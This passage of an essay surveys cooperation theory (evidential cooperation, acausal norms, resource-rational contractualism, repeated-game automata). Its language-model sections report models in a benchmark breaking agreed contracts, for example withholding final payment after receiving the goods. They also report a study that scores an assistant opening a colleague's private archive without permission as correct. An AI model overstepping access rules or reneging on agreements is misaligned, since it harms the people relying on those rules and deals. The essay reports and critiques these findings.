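Cooperators can also stop fighting over issues on which they are evenly divided. Oesterheld quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who thinks charities for and against gun control should "cancel" some of their funds and give the money to a cause they both support. If one side has $10 million, the other has $7 million and only the difference affects policy, each can give away $7 million without changing the result. On an evenly divided issue, the two sides' terms in the compromise utility function add up to zero only if both sides care equally strongly, which a count of supporters does not show.

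Another worry is that opponents at home may keep campaigning. Finnveden (2023) responds in *Implications of evidential cooperation in large worlds* that a supporter of faction A who switches to a shared cause weakens A only a little on their own planet. The switch is also evidence that supporters of faction B are doing the same on other planets, which strengthens A there. How far A's supporter should withdraw from campaigning depends on how much evidence their choice provides about B's supporters compared with A's.

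Oesterheld's fourth rule is to benefit many value systems at once and give less priority to concerns that few others share. Suppose ten cooperators with equal weights all care about freedom, and each also cares about their own tribe. If the same effort can give one cooperator 3 units through their tribe or all ten 1 unit each through freedom, the total rises by 3 with the first option and by 10 with the second. Tribal concerns may also cancel out, because many have opponents as well as supporters. However, Oesterheld admits that some agents may care only about things that nobody else values, and they lose if resources move to shared concerns. Others may care about shared concerns only once their own wellbeing has reached some threshold.

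A more general version is to increase the agents' total utility instead of one's own. If an action benefits everyone, the agent doesn't need to know how to weight each agent's utility, because the weighted sum rises whatever the weights are. Otherwise, the agent needs to know how to measure the total. When Alice and Bob simply maximised the sum of their utilities, the total rose but Bob ended up worse off than without a deal.

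The sixth rule is to serve whichever prominent value systems have the most at stake in a decision. It demands much more than the first, because an agent must put other values ahead of its own whenever they have more at stake, even if the sacrifice is large. In effect, the agent counts only the largest stakes instead of adding up all of them. This works well if one party stands to gain 50 and a few others stand to lose 1 each, but if one party stands to gain 10 and twenty others stand to lose 1 each, following the rule lowers the total by 10.

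Oesterheld's strongest rule is to ask whether superrational agents with other values would plausibly reach the same decision. This tests whether the agent is using the weights that all cooperators need to share, since an agent that secretly favours itself should notice that the others would decide differently. The agent has to imagine the others with its own skills and opportunities, because agents in different positions often should do different things. If all the cooperators overlook the same value system, they will still agree with one another, so the test can't detect the error.

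### Gloor's practical procedure

An agent could follow all seven rules and still not know what to work on. In the CLR post on the ideal procedure, Gloor also offers a procedure that people might use, and tries to err on the side of making it too simple.

The procedure begins with the value systems that people on Earth hold. The agent weights each by how many of its supporters take cooperation without communication seriously, and by how influential those supporters are. These people's values serve mainly as evidence of what distant agents want. The procedure needs only similar reasoners somewhere else who hold similar values. It doesn't require one person's decisions to correlate with those of others on Earth, which Gloor considers highly debatable.

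The agent then corrects for historical accident. A small movement may lean towards certain values just because its founders held them, and surveys of moral intuitions can suggest how common those values would otherwise have been. Suppose 70 of 100 interested people hold value system A, 25 hold B and 5 hold C, while surveys suggest a split of 50, 30 and 20. Moving halfway towards the survey figures would give weights of 60, 27.5 and 12.5. Gloor gives no formula for how far to move, so C's weight in this example could be anything from 5 to 20.

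An agent can find out which projects would help a value system most by talking to that value system's supporters and checking their reasoning. Nobody has time to study every unfamiliar value system in depth, so Gloor suggests choosing which to study at random, with higher probabilities for the more common ones. An agent that draws a rare value system and studies it may then be unusually well placed to help it.

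Randomising also lets agents divide up work without talking. Oesterheld describes a game in which 20 people each decide whether to reply to a letter. If exactly five reply, those five get $1 billion each, and otherwise nobody gets anything. Maximising the total tells the players that five should reply but not which five. If they all reason alike, the best they can do is to reply with a probability of 1/4 each, which gives a probability of

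(20 choose 5) × (1/4)<sup>5</sup> × (3/4)<sup>15</sup> ≈ 20%

that exactly five do. Choosing what to study is much more forgiving because the numbers need not be exact. If each of 100 agents studies C with a probability of 12.5%, usually between 6 and 19 of them will do so, and there is almost no chance that C gets nobody. If everyone simply studied the most common value system, C would certainly get nobody. But the method only works for agents who will follow through on an unwelcome draw.

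Next, the agent looks for ways to make its list of projects less harmful and more widely useful. It gives lower priority to projects through which supporters of different values would damage each other, and adjusts the rest where little value would be lost. For example, suppose a project gives A 10 units but takes 8 from C, and a modified version gives A 9 and takes only 1 from C. The change leaves A 1 unit worse off and C 7 units better off. Gloor also recommends looking for projects that nearly everyone would welcome but that are not good enough for anybody's own list. The agent gives extra weight to value systems that lose more than others from these changes, to compensate them.

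The agent then chooses a project. If it is clearly better placed for one than other interested people on Earth are, it should mostly work on that one. If several are close, it picks one at random, using the adjusted weights. It also looks for easy ways to help the value systems it isn't working on, perhaps by spending an hour a month thinking about one drawn at random. Because returns diminish, the first hour of attention to a neglected value system may reveal something easy and valuable to do. People who know each other can do better by agreeing on who does what. Finally, the agent checks its plan against Oesterheld's seven rules, in case the procedure has produced something absurd.

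Compared with the ideal procedure, the agent saves the most computation by not predicting how every cooperator would respond to each set of weights. Instead, it makes one rough correction for those who lose out. Many of the remaining steps require judgement, and Gloor concedes that the errors might cancel out all the gains. Gloor hopes that if people sincerely try to be impartial, their mistakes will favour each value system about as often as they harm it, though self-serving bias could prevent this.

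### Shared aims or comparative advantage

Cooperators can concentrate on convergent priorities, which are aims that several value systems share, or each can do what it is unusually good at, even if that benefits only other agents' values. Gloor expects a mixture of the two. For example, value systems A to D might form one cluster around a shared aim and E to H another, with some overlap, while agents with special skills or positions might work for value systems that are otherwise very hard to help.

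Gloor tentatively considers convergent priorities safer, because the agent's own values gain something whatever its partners do. Suppose an agent can produce 10 units for its own values by pursuing its top aim. It can also work on an aim it shares with three other value systems, which gives 7 units to its own values and 7 to each of the others. Or it can use a special skill to give 40 units to one other value system and nothing to its own. If its partners make the same kind of choice, it receives 21 units from the three who share its aim, or 40 from an agent with a suitable skill. Some of this help may never arrive, because the partners' decisions are not linked to its own or because they choose badly.

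| Share of the expected help that arrives | Own top aim | Shared aim | Comparative advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 7 | 0 |
| 20% | 10 | 11.2 | 8 |
| 50% | 10 | 17.5 | 20 |
| All | 10 | 28 | 40 |

Pursuing the shared aim works better than pursuing the agent's own top aim once about 14% of the help arrives. Following comparative advantage also works better than pursuing the agent's own top aim once 25% arrives, and it is the best of the three rules above about 37%.

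Finnveden applies the idea to two groups of people who care about the long-term future, one mainly wanting to bring about very good outcomes and the other mainly wanting to prevent suffering. Finnveden suggests that both should choose their work somewhat less by their values and somewhat more by comparative advantage. On a rough guess, a person's decisions are at least 10% as much evidence about people with different values as about people with the same values, so that person should give the others' values at least 10% as much weight as their own. At exactly 10%, the agent in the table should still pursue its own top aim, which is worth 10, compared with 9.1 for the shared aim and 4 for its special skill. Choosing by comparative advantage would therefore require either a stronger link between agents or a much larger difference in ability.

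Gains from shared aims can also be very large. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) gives a stylised example in which people can fund either simulations of themselves or something that everyone values. Each person gets 1 unit of utility if they all fund their own simulations, and 1,000 if they all agree to fund the shared good. The agreement produces this gain only if people have both personal and shared goals. If their values fully converge, they will fund the shared good without an agreement, and if they have no values in common, there is no shared good to fund.

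The safer approach also helps value systems unequally. If everyone works on popular aims, a value system with unusual priorities gets little help, even though its supporters may be working for everyone else. Gloor therefore thinks that people should work on popular aims only when that is their comparative advantage. Gloor considers it fairly tractable for people to judge this by comparing themselves with others on Earth, and expects that to do about as much good as a comparison with unknown agents across the universe, which sounds impossible to make.

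Comparative advantage could apply even to whole universes. If the laws of physics vary between universes, some may be much better than others for producing things that some agents value. Suppose the inhabitants of universe 1 want widgets, but can make only 2 widgets or 10 diamonds from a unit of matter. The inhabitants of universe 2 want diamonds, but can make 9 widgets or 3 diamonds from the same amount. If each population uses one unit to make what it wants, the total is 2 widgets and 3 diamonds. If each instead makes what the other wants, the total is 9 widgets and 10 diamonds. Both then get more of what they want, provided they value it in whichever universe it exists.

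Specialisation offers nothing to the many people who do not care about goods that can never reach them. Other agents might want variety within each universe, or a small monument in every universe, and cooperators could use a few resources to satisfy such wishes instead of specialising fully. A product that partly satisfies several value systems may do better than one that satisfies a single value system perfectly. The information problem is also much worse than in Gloor's procedure. To find its speciality, a civilisation has to know what its own universe makes well, what others make well and what their inhabitants want. A mature civilisation might learn some of this by simulating other universes, but people today can't.

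Describing this as trade may be misleading here too. The cooperators exchange no goods, and if they all maximise the same weighted sum of their utilities and those utilities are separable, a civilisation that knows the weights doesn't need to know what other universes can make.

### How many value systems to include

Gloor argues that an agent should not try to benefit as many value systems as possible in order to gain more potential partners. Each new partner divides its effort among all the value systems in the compromise, and the agent has to do the same. If *n* agents with *n* different goals divide their effort equally, each goal receives *n* × 1/*n*, or one agent's worth of effort, however large *n* is. The gains come from shared aims and comparative advantage, not from the number of participants.

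With unlimited computation, the agent should still include everyone, because a longer list makes it more likely that some value system suits its situation exactly. But studying each one takes time. Suppose the agent's best project for any given value system is worth a random amount between 0 and 1. The agent spends 0.1% of its time studying each of *n* value systems, and the rest of its time on the best project it finds. On average, that project is worth *n*/(*n* + 1).

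| Value systems studied | Average value of the best project | Time left for it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.750 | 99.7% | 0.748 |
| 30 | 0.968 | 97% | 0.939 |
| 300 | 0.997 | 70% | 0.698 |

In this simple model, the best number of value systems to study is about 30, and studying 300 is worse than studying 3. The exact figures depend on the assumptions, but each value system takes equally long to study, and the first few add far more than the later ones.

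Gloor concludes that people should mostly cooperate with value systems they already know: "Direct acquaintance is a comparative advantage". If distant civilisations follow the same rule, values like ours will still receive help, because some of those civilisations presumably know them. Finnveden agrees that human values are a good place to start, because we can be more confident that somebody holds them and we can benefit them by supporting people who already promote them.

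The case for including alien values depends partly on how precisely an agent has to understand them. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that human values are fragile. A mind that had nearly all of them but lacked our dislike of boredom might replay one excellent experience for ever. If alien values are just as fragile, rough guesses about them are nearly useless. Oesterheld thinks Yudkowsky overstates this, and points out that a cooperator does not have to benefit any particular species. A guess that misses one value system will probably land near another if agents' values are spread fairly continuously, but even a near miss may help nobody if those values form small clusters with wide gaps between them.

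Some actions require little knowledge of alien values. Oesterheld expects many evolved agents to care about satisfying the preferences of at least some others, so working on such common concerns has a good chance of benefiting somebody. An agent can also leave the details to successors who will know more. Nguyen and Aldred's main practical example is building AI systems that are cooperative towards other value systems, whatever those turn out to be.

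Oesterheld adds a qualification in a note to Gloor's post. Suppose that on one theory of correlation, an agent's choice is linked to 10 agents who share its values and to nobody else. On another, it is linked to a million who share its values and 200,000 who don't. The agent's choice matters far more if the second theory is true, so it has reason to act as if that theory is true, even if it considers it less likely. This is an argument for taking broad correlations seriously, but it doesn't show that the agent should study more value systems than it has time for.

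### Norms instead of trades

An agent may not need a list of value systems if cooperators everywhere would agree on some general norms. Critch (2023) argues for this in *Acausal normalcy*, a post about agents that reach agreements without causal contact. In the usual story, two civilisations run simulations of each other, with further simulations nested inside them, until they settle on a trade. Critch thinks reasoning about each other takes much less computation than this, and that it is more efficient to ask what civilisations in general would value or tolerate than to look for individual trading partners.

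To show that such reasoning need not go round in circles, Critch uses a result called Payor's lemma. Let *x* be the statement that everyone cooperates, and let ☐ mean "it is provable that". Suppose that we can prove

☐(☐*x* → *x*) → *x*.

Everyone cooperates if they can prove that a proof of cooperation would lead to cooperation. The lemma's six-line proof shows that *x* is then provable, without simulating any agent.

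Critch thinks the most likely norms concern boundaries, such as a cell membrane, a person's skin, a garden fence or a national border. Respecting a boundary means getting consent from whoever is on the other side before crossing it. A norm against entering someone's home without consent is more likely to be widely accepted than one about following each season's fashions. At a larger scale, a civilisation should get the consent of another's inhabitants before visiting their planet. These rules are much simpler than "maximise the weighted sum", and an agent can follow them without knowing what anyone else wants.

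One reader of the post asked why civilisations would settle on norms instead of merging their utility functions, as Oesterheld proposes. Critch replied that they would first have to agree on how to merge them, for example by adding utilities as in Harsanyi's theorem or by multiplying gains as in Nash bargaining. They would also need protection against an agent that had altered itself to have exaggerated preferences to gain more influence over the result. Critch therefore regards norms about boundaries as more fundamental than any shared utility function. This is a reasonable point about what agents must settle first, but it doesn't show that norms secure most of the gains. Two agents that respect each other's boundaries and otherwise pursue their own goals avoid harming each other, but they miss every trade that would have made both better off.

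A review of the post accepts that abstract reasoning will usually replace simulation but questions most of the rest. The reviewer argues that human moral philosophy may reflect peculiarities of our species, and that most civilisations might share a norm we would never guess, such as a hatred of logarithmic spirals. The reviewer also finds little mathematical support for the role of boundaries, and doubts that proofs are the right model, because searching for them is intractable and the known results cover only simple games. A further objection is that powerful agents may see little need to be considerate to others who can't threaten them. Another reader suggested a middle course of modelling other civilisations coarsely, much as people use ideas like "government" and "economy" to predict a society without simulating every citizen.

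*Schelling Goodness, and Shared Morality as a Goal* (2026) offers a more explicit method for finding widely shared norms, based on Thomas Schelling's work on how people coordinate without talking. Two people who have to meet in Paris tomorrow, and who both know that the phone network is down, will probably choose the Eiffel Tower at noon. Each picks what the other is most likely to pick, so an option that stands out slightly becomes much more likely. In the essay's moral example, members of many successful civilisations must say whether stealing is good or bad, and each tries to give the most common answer. The argument for "bad" is short. Any group, whether of people or civilisations, needs stable expectations about who controls which resources, and it is hard to describe a society that could function with the opposite norm. Everyone can expect others to notice this, which makes "bad" the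 obvious answer.

A norm such as one against theft takes little computation to find, but it gives an agent limited guidance. It holds only when other things are equal, so an agent that could relieve a great deal of suffering through a small theft learns that the theft counts against the plan, but not how much. Civilisations can also recognise the norm without following it, so an agent's ability to identify it is not evidence that its partners will comply.

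The answer can also depend on how the question is framed. A reply to the essay points out that a civilisation that steals only from outsiders might accept "stealing is bad" as the common answer but find the question unnatural. It would prefer to ask separately about stealing from one's own group and stealing from outsiders, and might expect wide agreement that the first is bad and the second is good. The essay responds that such a civilisation already recognises the norm within its own group and has merely failed to apply it at the next scale up. But agents in separate universes are all outsiders to each other, so a norm that covers only one's own group would not protect them from each other.

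## Rules that approximate a negotiated agreement

A norm against theft doesn't specify which exceptions are acceptable. A hungry office worker who knows that an absent colleague keeps granola bars in her desk might decide whether to take one by imagining what she would say if he could ask her. Levine, Chater and colleagues (2024) give this example in *Resource-rational contractualism*, which builds a theory of moral judgement around imagined agreements.

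In this version of contractualism, the ideal decision is the one that everyone affected would reach by bargaining with full information and unlimited time. Real bargaining takes too long for most decisions, so people use quicker mechanisms that usually lead to a similar result. The 2024 article presents this as an account of how people think. The 2025 paper by Levine and colleagues applies the same ideal to AI systems and gives a formula for choosing a mechanism. The ideal bargain may not have the greatest total benefit, because the plan that does may leave someone worse off than no deal, as with Alice and Bob.

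### Simplifying the process and the content

People can simplify the process of bargaining by simulating a negotiation or by remembering the result of an earlier one. They can simplify its content by settling a general standard instead of a single case. The standard may be a set of weights for each person's welfare or a rule about actions. These choices give nine combinations:

| | A single case | Weights for people's welfare | A rule for many cases |
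|---|---|---|---|
| Real bargaining | Neighbours agree to one late party | A health agency negotiates how to share out limited resources | A legislature debates a law |
| Simulated bargaining | Someone imagines whether an absent colleague would agree (virtual bargaining) | Someone imagines whether a friend would feel undervalued | Someone asks what would happen if everyone did the same (universalisation) |
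| Remembered bargaining | A teacher follows a precedent | Parents apply their usual policy of counting each child's wishes equally | A customer obeys "no cutting in" |

Weights suit people who deal with each other often but in varied situations. Friends would find it tedious to negotiate every favour, but if each knows roughly how much the other's interests should count, they can weigh gains and losses as problems arise. This is a compromise utility function on a small scale, except that the weights usually depend on the setting. A kindergarten teacher gives his pupils' welfare a high weight in the classroom and a much lower one when he visits his parents for the holidays. The reasoning behind Treutlein's result about shared weights implies that such shifts miss some gains, but they spare the teacher from weighing his pupils against his parents in every decision.

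Rules suit situations that recur. A rule against stealing from one particular woman on 7 May would never be wrong, but it would save no effort because nobody would need it twice. A rule against doing anything would cover every situation, but it would be wrong whenever something needed doing. A useful rule falls between these extremes and saves enough thinking to outweigh its errors. Rules also make cooperation easier to check. Bystanders can see whether someone waited their turn much more easily than they can see how that person weighed everyone's welfare.

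Remembered standards can go out of date. Early in the COVID pandemic, many people followed broad rules such as complete isolation, and later worked out exceptions for small groups of friends and time spent outdoors. Levine and colleagues expect people to put more effort into a decision when the situation is unusual or the stakes are high. They also expect people to question a rule when they would gain from renegotiating it, as when two coworkers want the same office and the one with less seniority has more bargaining power.

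### Three ways to decide about a queue

Suppose ten people are queuing for coffee and each order takes a minute. The woman at the back will miss her train, which would cost her $30, unless she goes to the front. If she does, the other nine each have to wait another minute, which costs them $0.50 each.

The fixed rule "no cutting in" takes almost no effort to apply, but under it she waits, which leaves the ten people $25.50 worse off in total than if she had gone first. The rule also excludes exceptions that most people accept. For example, a customer who was given the wrong coffee can perhaps go back to the front, though someone who is merely in a hurry cannot.

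Universalisation takes more work because she has to predict how others would behave. She asks what would happen if everyone felt free to do what she is considering. The words "felt free" matter because everyone can be free to become a dentist without harm, even though things would go badly if everyone became one. If everyone in a hurry felt free to go to the front, several people would compete for first place every morning and the queue would break down, so she should wait. *How do People Universalize?* points out that a full prediction would be extremely complex, since each person plans while anticipating everyone else's moves. It compares people's judgements with models that range from quick heuristics to more exhaustive search.

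Her answer also depends on how she describes the action. If only people about to miss a train felt free to skip the queue, someone might do so once a week and the queue would survive. Universalisation can also go wrong when other people will not do the same. Like Hofstadter's argument, it compares universal cooperation with universal defection, but Hofstadter's players expect others to reason as they do, while people who universalise only imagine everyone acting alike. In the 20-player donation game, a player who follows this rule cooperates even if she knows that the other 19 will defect, and therefore gets nothing.

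To simulate a bargain, the woman has to imagine what the other nine would accept. They would not give up a minute for nothing, but she could pay them. Under the Nash bargaining solution, she pays each of them $3.05, and all ten people end up $2.55 better off than if she had waited. She would not find this deal by applying the rule or by universalising.

However, she needs to know what a minute is worth to nine strangers, and asking them could take longer than queuing. If she guesses, she may overlook that one of them has a train to catch too. She might also go to the front without paying, reasoning that the others would have accepted payment. She would then gain $30 and each of them would lose $0.50, which is not the deal they would have accepted.

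The exception for the wrong coffee is harder to explain by bargaining over a single case. Moving anyone from the back to the front saves that person nine minutes and makes nine others each wait a minute longer, whatever the reason for the move. Levine and colleagues explain the exception by the purpose of a queue, which is to share out waiting and coffee fairly. The customer with the wrong coffee has already waited once. People can often infer such a purpose by asking why anyone would have agreed to the rule, and then judge exceptions by it, which is much easier than working out what would be best for everybody.

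### How people judge queue-jumpers

In an early experiment on universalisation, participants were told exactly what would happen if others copied an action. One example was that a fishing village's fish population would collapse by the time seven people used a new kind of hook. Kwon, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2023), in *When it is not out of line to get out of line*, tested whether people also universalise when they have to work out the consequences themselves.

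Participants watched clips of a video game in which eight characters queue for water. In each of 39 maps, one character leaves the queue and heads straight for a water source. One group of 49 people rated how morally acceptable this was, on a scale from −50 to 50. Another group of 50 rated how much better or worse off everyone would be if they all felt free to do the same. Kwon and colleagues excluded 17 people who failed control questions.

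Kwon and colleagues also simulated each map with all eight characters taking the shortest available path to water, and calculated how much time the group would gain or lose. These results had a correlation of 0.84 with the second group's ratings, so the simulation captured most of what people imagined. They then compared the moral ratings with this measure of universalisation and with four measures of the single queue-jumper's actual effects. The last column below shows, for each measure, the share of participants whose individual ratings it significantly helped to predict.

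| Measure | Correlation with average moral rating | Share of participants |
|---|---|---|
| Time the group would gain if everyone left the queue | 0.65 | 64% |
| Time the group gained from the one queue-jumper | 0.73 | 51% |
| Places that others lost | −0.63 | 59% |
| Time that others lost | −0.67 | 31% |
| Increase in the gap between first and last to finish | 0.17 | 26% |

A statistical model with all five measures had a correlation of 0.89 with the average moral ratings, and 0.84 without universalisation. In one map, a narrow path led to a single well. A character who sneaked ahead there increased total welfare and equality while doing little harm, but participants still judged the action wrong. If everyone had felt free to do it, they would all have been worse off.

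The improvement from 0.84 to 0.89 is modest for a model fitted to only 39 averages, and people may have been responding to something else that tends to accompany universalisation. The evidence against rigid rule-following is clearer, because every participant accepted queue-jumping in some maps. People also differed in their methods, and about a third showed no clear sign of universalising even though they watched the same clips as the rest.

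### Judging what an absent person would accept

The 2024 article also describes an experiment on virtual bargaining, in which participants judged whether someone could paint a neighbour's house blue for a large sum while the neighbour was out of reach. They tended to find this acceptable if the neighbour would get enough of the money to have agreed to it. Virtual bargaining explained these judgements better than a fixed rule against interfering with other people's property, which would forbid the painting whatever the neighbour's share, or a calculation of total welfare, which might permit it even if the neighbour got nothing.

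*Resource-Rational Virtual Bargaining for Moral Judgment* (Trujillo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) works towards a probabilistic model of such judgements. The model starts from the same ideal, in which everyone affected by a decision meets to negotiate. An experiment on AI later took the stories from this research and from the house-painting study as its starting point.

### Effort and accuracy in language models

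In that experiment, from the 2025 paper, Levine and colleagues used four language models (DeepSeek R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, o3 and o4-mini) to compare how much computation the mechanisms used and how accurate they were. The researchers developed their instructions on 130 cases about a man called Hank, whose neighbour is away. In one case, a stranger offers Hank $1 million to replace a flower in the neighbour's flowerbed with a plastic one. In another, the stranger offers him 10 cents to pour concrete down the drains.

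The main test had 240 cases in which an AI agent considers breaking a rule. In half of them, which Levine and colleagues call hard, breaking the rule would do slight harm and benefit everyone, including the person the rule protects. For example, an assistant could save a project by opening the private archive of Chloe, a colleague nobody can reach, to retrieve one work email. Chloe's bonus and job depend on the project. Levine and colleagues counted breaking the rule as the right answer in these cases. In the other half, the easy cases, breaking the rule would do more harm and bring a smaller benefit to just one party, and they counted following the rule as the right answer.

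Each model tackled the cases under four sets of instructions. Levine and colleagues measured effort by the amount of text that the model produced.

| Instructions | Effort | Accuracy on easy cases | Accuracy on hard cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just answer yes or no | Very low | Nearly perfect | Reasonable |
| Apply the most obvious rules | Low | Nearly perfect | Low |
| Simulate a negotiation | Highest | Nearly perfect | Nearly perfect |
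| Choose between rules and a negotiation | Intermediate | Nearly perfect | Generally high |

Under the last set of instructions, the models usually applied rules to the easy cases and simulated a negotiation more often for the hard ones. These instructions helped o4-mini, the smallest model, the most.

However, the scores measure agreement with the theory. Levine and colleagues chose the right answers by asking what would benefit all the parties, so instructions to simulate a mutually beneficial agreement gave a model an obvious advantage. Some of those answers are debatable. Hank's neighbour would presumably accept a plastic flower for a share of $1 million, but the story doesn't require Hank to share it.

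The bargaining instructions also told the models to assume that their answers would not necessarily set a precedent. This assumption removes one of Hooker's main reasons for following rules: other people can rely on them. If Chloe knew that an assistant would open her archive whenever it concluded that she would agree, she could no longer treat the archive as private.

The value of simulating a negotiation depends on how common hard cases are. Half the cases in this test are hard by design. If only one real decision in 100 is hard, an agent that always follows the rule can still be right 99% of the time. Simulating a negotiation for every decision would then be worthwhile only if the few errors were very serious, or if simulation took very little effort.

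### Objections to the theory

In June 2026, *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published 27 commentaries on the 2024 article, along with a reply, *Agreements and disagreements with resource-rational contractualism*. In the reply, Levine, Chater and colleagues acknowledge that the commentaries clarify the theory's limits and revise the theory in response.

Lieder, Cheung and Maier argue in *What is Morality for?* that resource rationality could be combined in the same way with other moral aims, such as global consequentialism, which judges everything, including rules and motives, by its consequences. A rule against theft may approximate the greatest total welfare with little computation, just as easily as it approximates an ideal bargain. Kwon and colleagues' results do little to distinguish these possibilities. The version of universalisation that best predicted moral ratings added up everyone's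 gains and losses of time, as a utilitarian would, but a version that counted only the losses did almost as well. The house-painting experiment is better evidence for bargaining, because judgements there depended on whether the neighbour would gain enough to agree. The 2025 paper also accepts that designers could apply its approach to aims other than contractualism.

Another objection is that a rational bargain may be immoral. Malter and Metcalfe, in *Rational contractualist solutions are not perceived as moral*, asked people about two scenarios with outcomes that bargaining theory recommends. More than 80% judged the outcome immoral in one scenario, and this was the most common answer in the other. The 2024 article gives another example, of a worker with no better option who accepts very low pay and poor conditions. The worker and the employer both gain from the deal, but many people still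 think it is wrong. This objection is a serious problem for a theory of moral judgement. It matters less to agents who only want a deal that all of them will accept, though they may still care whether the deal is fair.

Egocentrism may also limit people's ability to simulate bargains, according to negotiation research cited by Mullen and Bauman (2026) in *Justice, egocentrism, and resource-rational contractualism*. Spending more effort on a simulation will not necessarily correct an agent's mistaken view of what the other side wants. *The challenge of moral hierarchy in resource-rational contractualism* (2026) argues that people do not seem to choose a mechanism only by how much computation they have available, partly because they prefer some kinds of judgement to others and because remembered rules continue to influence them.

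Lloyd argues in *Animals, future generations, and resource-rational contractualism* that the theory cannot easily explain many judgements about animals and future people, who cannot take part in a bargain. Levine and colleagues had conceded a similar point about infants, who have almost no bargaining power, and suggested that parents' sense of duty has a different origin. They also proposed that people sometimes extend a standard beyond the cases where bargaining justifies it, as when a shopkeeper treats a passing tourist as courteously as a regular customer. In Oesterheld's scheme, those who cannot cooperate count only to the extent that some cooperator cares about them, so an agent that wants to reduce animal suffering can bring animals' interests into the compromise.

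The theory must also explain how the mind represents a contract. A contract might resemble a computer program that specifies what each party must do. But real contracts are often deliberately vague, because nobody can foresee every circumstance. A probabilistic program could handle some of this vagueness, for instance by permitting an action if the other person very probably wants it.

### Making an agreement and keeping it

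Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*, use a definite representation of this kind to test language models. They treat a contract as a constraint on what the parties may do, and count a pair of plans as compliant if it has at least a 95% probability of satisfying the terms. In their benchmark, a customer and a supplier negotiate a catering contract in ordinary language and then carry it out over 11 weeks. In the harder versions, prices change unpredictably, ingredients spoil and some deliveries go missing.

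Three recent models negotiated in all nine pairings, three times in each of six environments. They reached agreement in 159 of 162 negotiations, but about 15% of the contracts did not benefit both parties. Uncertainty caused most of these problems. In the four easier environments, all nine pairings produced mutually beneficial contracts on average, but only three pairings did so in one of the two most uncertain environments, and seven in the other.

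A simple heuristic did better than the models, and its advantage grew as uncertainty increased. Each negotiator starts with an ambitious target and lowers it as the deadline approaches. It accepts any offer that meets its current target, and otherwise proposes a contract slightly above that target. The comparison somewhat overstates the heuristic's advantage, because the researchers ran it with many different settings and used the best resulting contracts. Even so, the results show that negotiators can find good deals under uncertainty without simulating each other's reasoning in detail.

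The models also broke many contracts. Sajja and colleagues paired them with partners that complied as long as the models did. The models broke the contract first in 16% to 90% of games, depending on the model and its role, and easier terms did not reduce the problem. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest rate when it played the customer. It typically withheld the final payment after receiving all the goods.

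These results support Kuhlmeier and Dunfield's objection in *The third axis* that the theory starts too late in the process, because an effective contract also requires reliable partners. An agent can simulate the ideal bargain perfectly and still lose if the other side breaks it. Sajja and colleagues reduced breaches to about 3–13% of games by forbidding them or by telling the models that they would deal with the same partner again. The models also earned less, because much of their earlier advantage had come from breaking contracts that their partners kept.

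## Simple strategies for repeated games and for readable programs

Partners who expect to meet again, like some of those in the catering experiment, can punish each other for cheating, and this takes very little computation. The best-known strategy of this kind, tit-for-tat, cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's previous move. Game theorists have modelled players as small machines to work out when such strategies can sustain cooperation. A limit on computation can make cooperation possible or destroy it, depending on the kind of limit.

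A convenient game for comparing the results is a prisoner's dilemma in which each of two players either cooperates by giving the other $3 or defects by keeping $1. If both cooperate, they get $3 each, and if both defect, they get $1 each. If only one cooperates, that player gets nothing and the other gets $4.

### How a limit on memory can help

Suppose the players know they will play exactly 100 rounds. In the last round, there are no later rounds for their choices to affect, so both defect. Nothing they do in round 99 can then change what happens in round 100, so they defect in round 99 too. The same reasoning, called backward induction, applies to every earlier round, so the players get $1 a round when they could have had $3.

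The textbook chapter *Reputation and Repeated Games* points out that this argument works only if the game has a last round. If the game never ends, two players can sustain cooperation by threatening to defect for ever after any defection. García and van Veelen add that cooperation can also be sustained when the ending is uncertain, if another round is likely, although strategies that never cooperate can be stable too.

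A player can exploit a known last round only by keeping track of the round number. The usual model of a player with limited memory is a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states. Each state specifies a move, and the partner's move determines the next state. Tit-for-tat needs two states, one for cooperating (C) and one for defecting (D).

In a game of three rounds, a player facing tit-for-tat has eight possible sequences of moves:

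| Player's moves | Tit-for-tat's moves | Player's total |
|---|---|---|
| C, C, C | C, C, C | $9 |
| C, C, D | C, C, C | $10 |
| C, D, C | C, C, D | $7 |
| C, D, D | C, C, D | $8 |
| D, C, C | C, D, C | $7 |
| D, C, D | C, D, C | $8 |
| D, D, C | C, D, D | $5 |
| D, D, D | C, D, D | $6 |

Against tit-for-tat, the only sequence that beats constant cooperation is to cooperate twice and then defect, which requires three states. Tit-for-tat cooperates in all three rounds against this sequence, so the machine gets the same input each time. A two-state machine that has cooperated twice on this input is stuck in a loop and will cooperate again. If both players are limited to two states, neither can do better against tit-for-tat than by playing it too, and they get $9 each when both do. If both can have three states, defecting in the last round earns more, and backward induction applies again.

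The same holds for longer games with these payoffs. Defecting before the last round gains $1 that round and loses $3 the next, so a player can do better than tit-for-tat only by cooperating until the last round and then defecting. This takes *T* states in a game of *T* rounds. Two tit-for-tat players are therefore in equilibrium whenever the limit is at least two states and less than *T*. Two players who always defect are also in equilibrium, so the limit makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it.

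In a game of *T* rounds, machines with *T* or more states can play any fixed sequence of moves, so against a predictable partner they can always defect just before the end. In 1985, Abraham Neyman showed that cooperation can survive even then if the players randomise. His *Cooperation, Repetition, and Automata* states that, for any whole number *k*, if the game is long enough and both machines have between *T*<sup>1/*k*</sup> and *T<sup>k</sup>* states, there is an equilibrium in which each player's average payoff is within 1/*k* of what mutual cooperation would give. With *k* = 3 and 1,000 rounds, the machines could have anything from 10 to a billion states, and each player would average at least $2.67 a round in that equilibrium. The theorem gives no minimum length, however, so 1,000 rounds may be too few. Against an unpredictable partner, a machine needs states for responding to many possible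 histories as well as for counting rounds, and even a billion may be too few for both.

Machines with too many states cannot sustain cooperation in equilibrium. To be able to carry out any strategy for *T* rounds, a machine needs one state for each history of the partner's moves, or 2<sup>*T*</sup> − 1 states in total. That is 7 states for three rounds and about 10<sup>30</sup> for 100 rounds. Neyman shows that once the number of states grows exponentially with *T* at a fast enough rate, the equilibria are the same as for unlimited players, who always defect.

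A later paper, Neyman's *Finitely Repeated Games with Finite Automata*, shows that below that level, long games can have almost any equilibrium in which each player gets at least what it could guarantee itself. Some of these equilibria divide the gains very unequally, and the theorem does not determine which one the players will reach.

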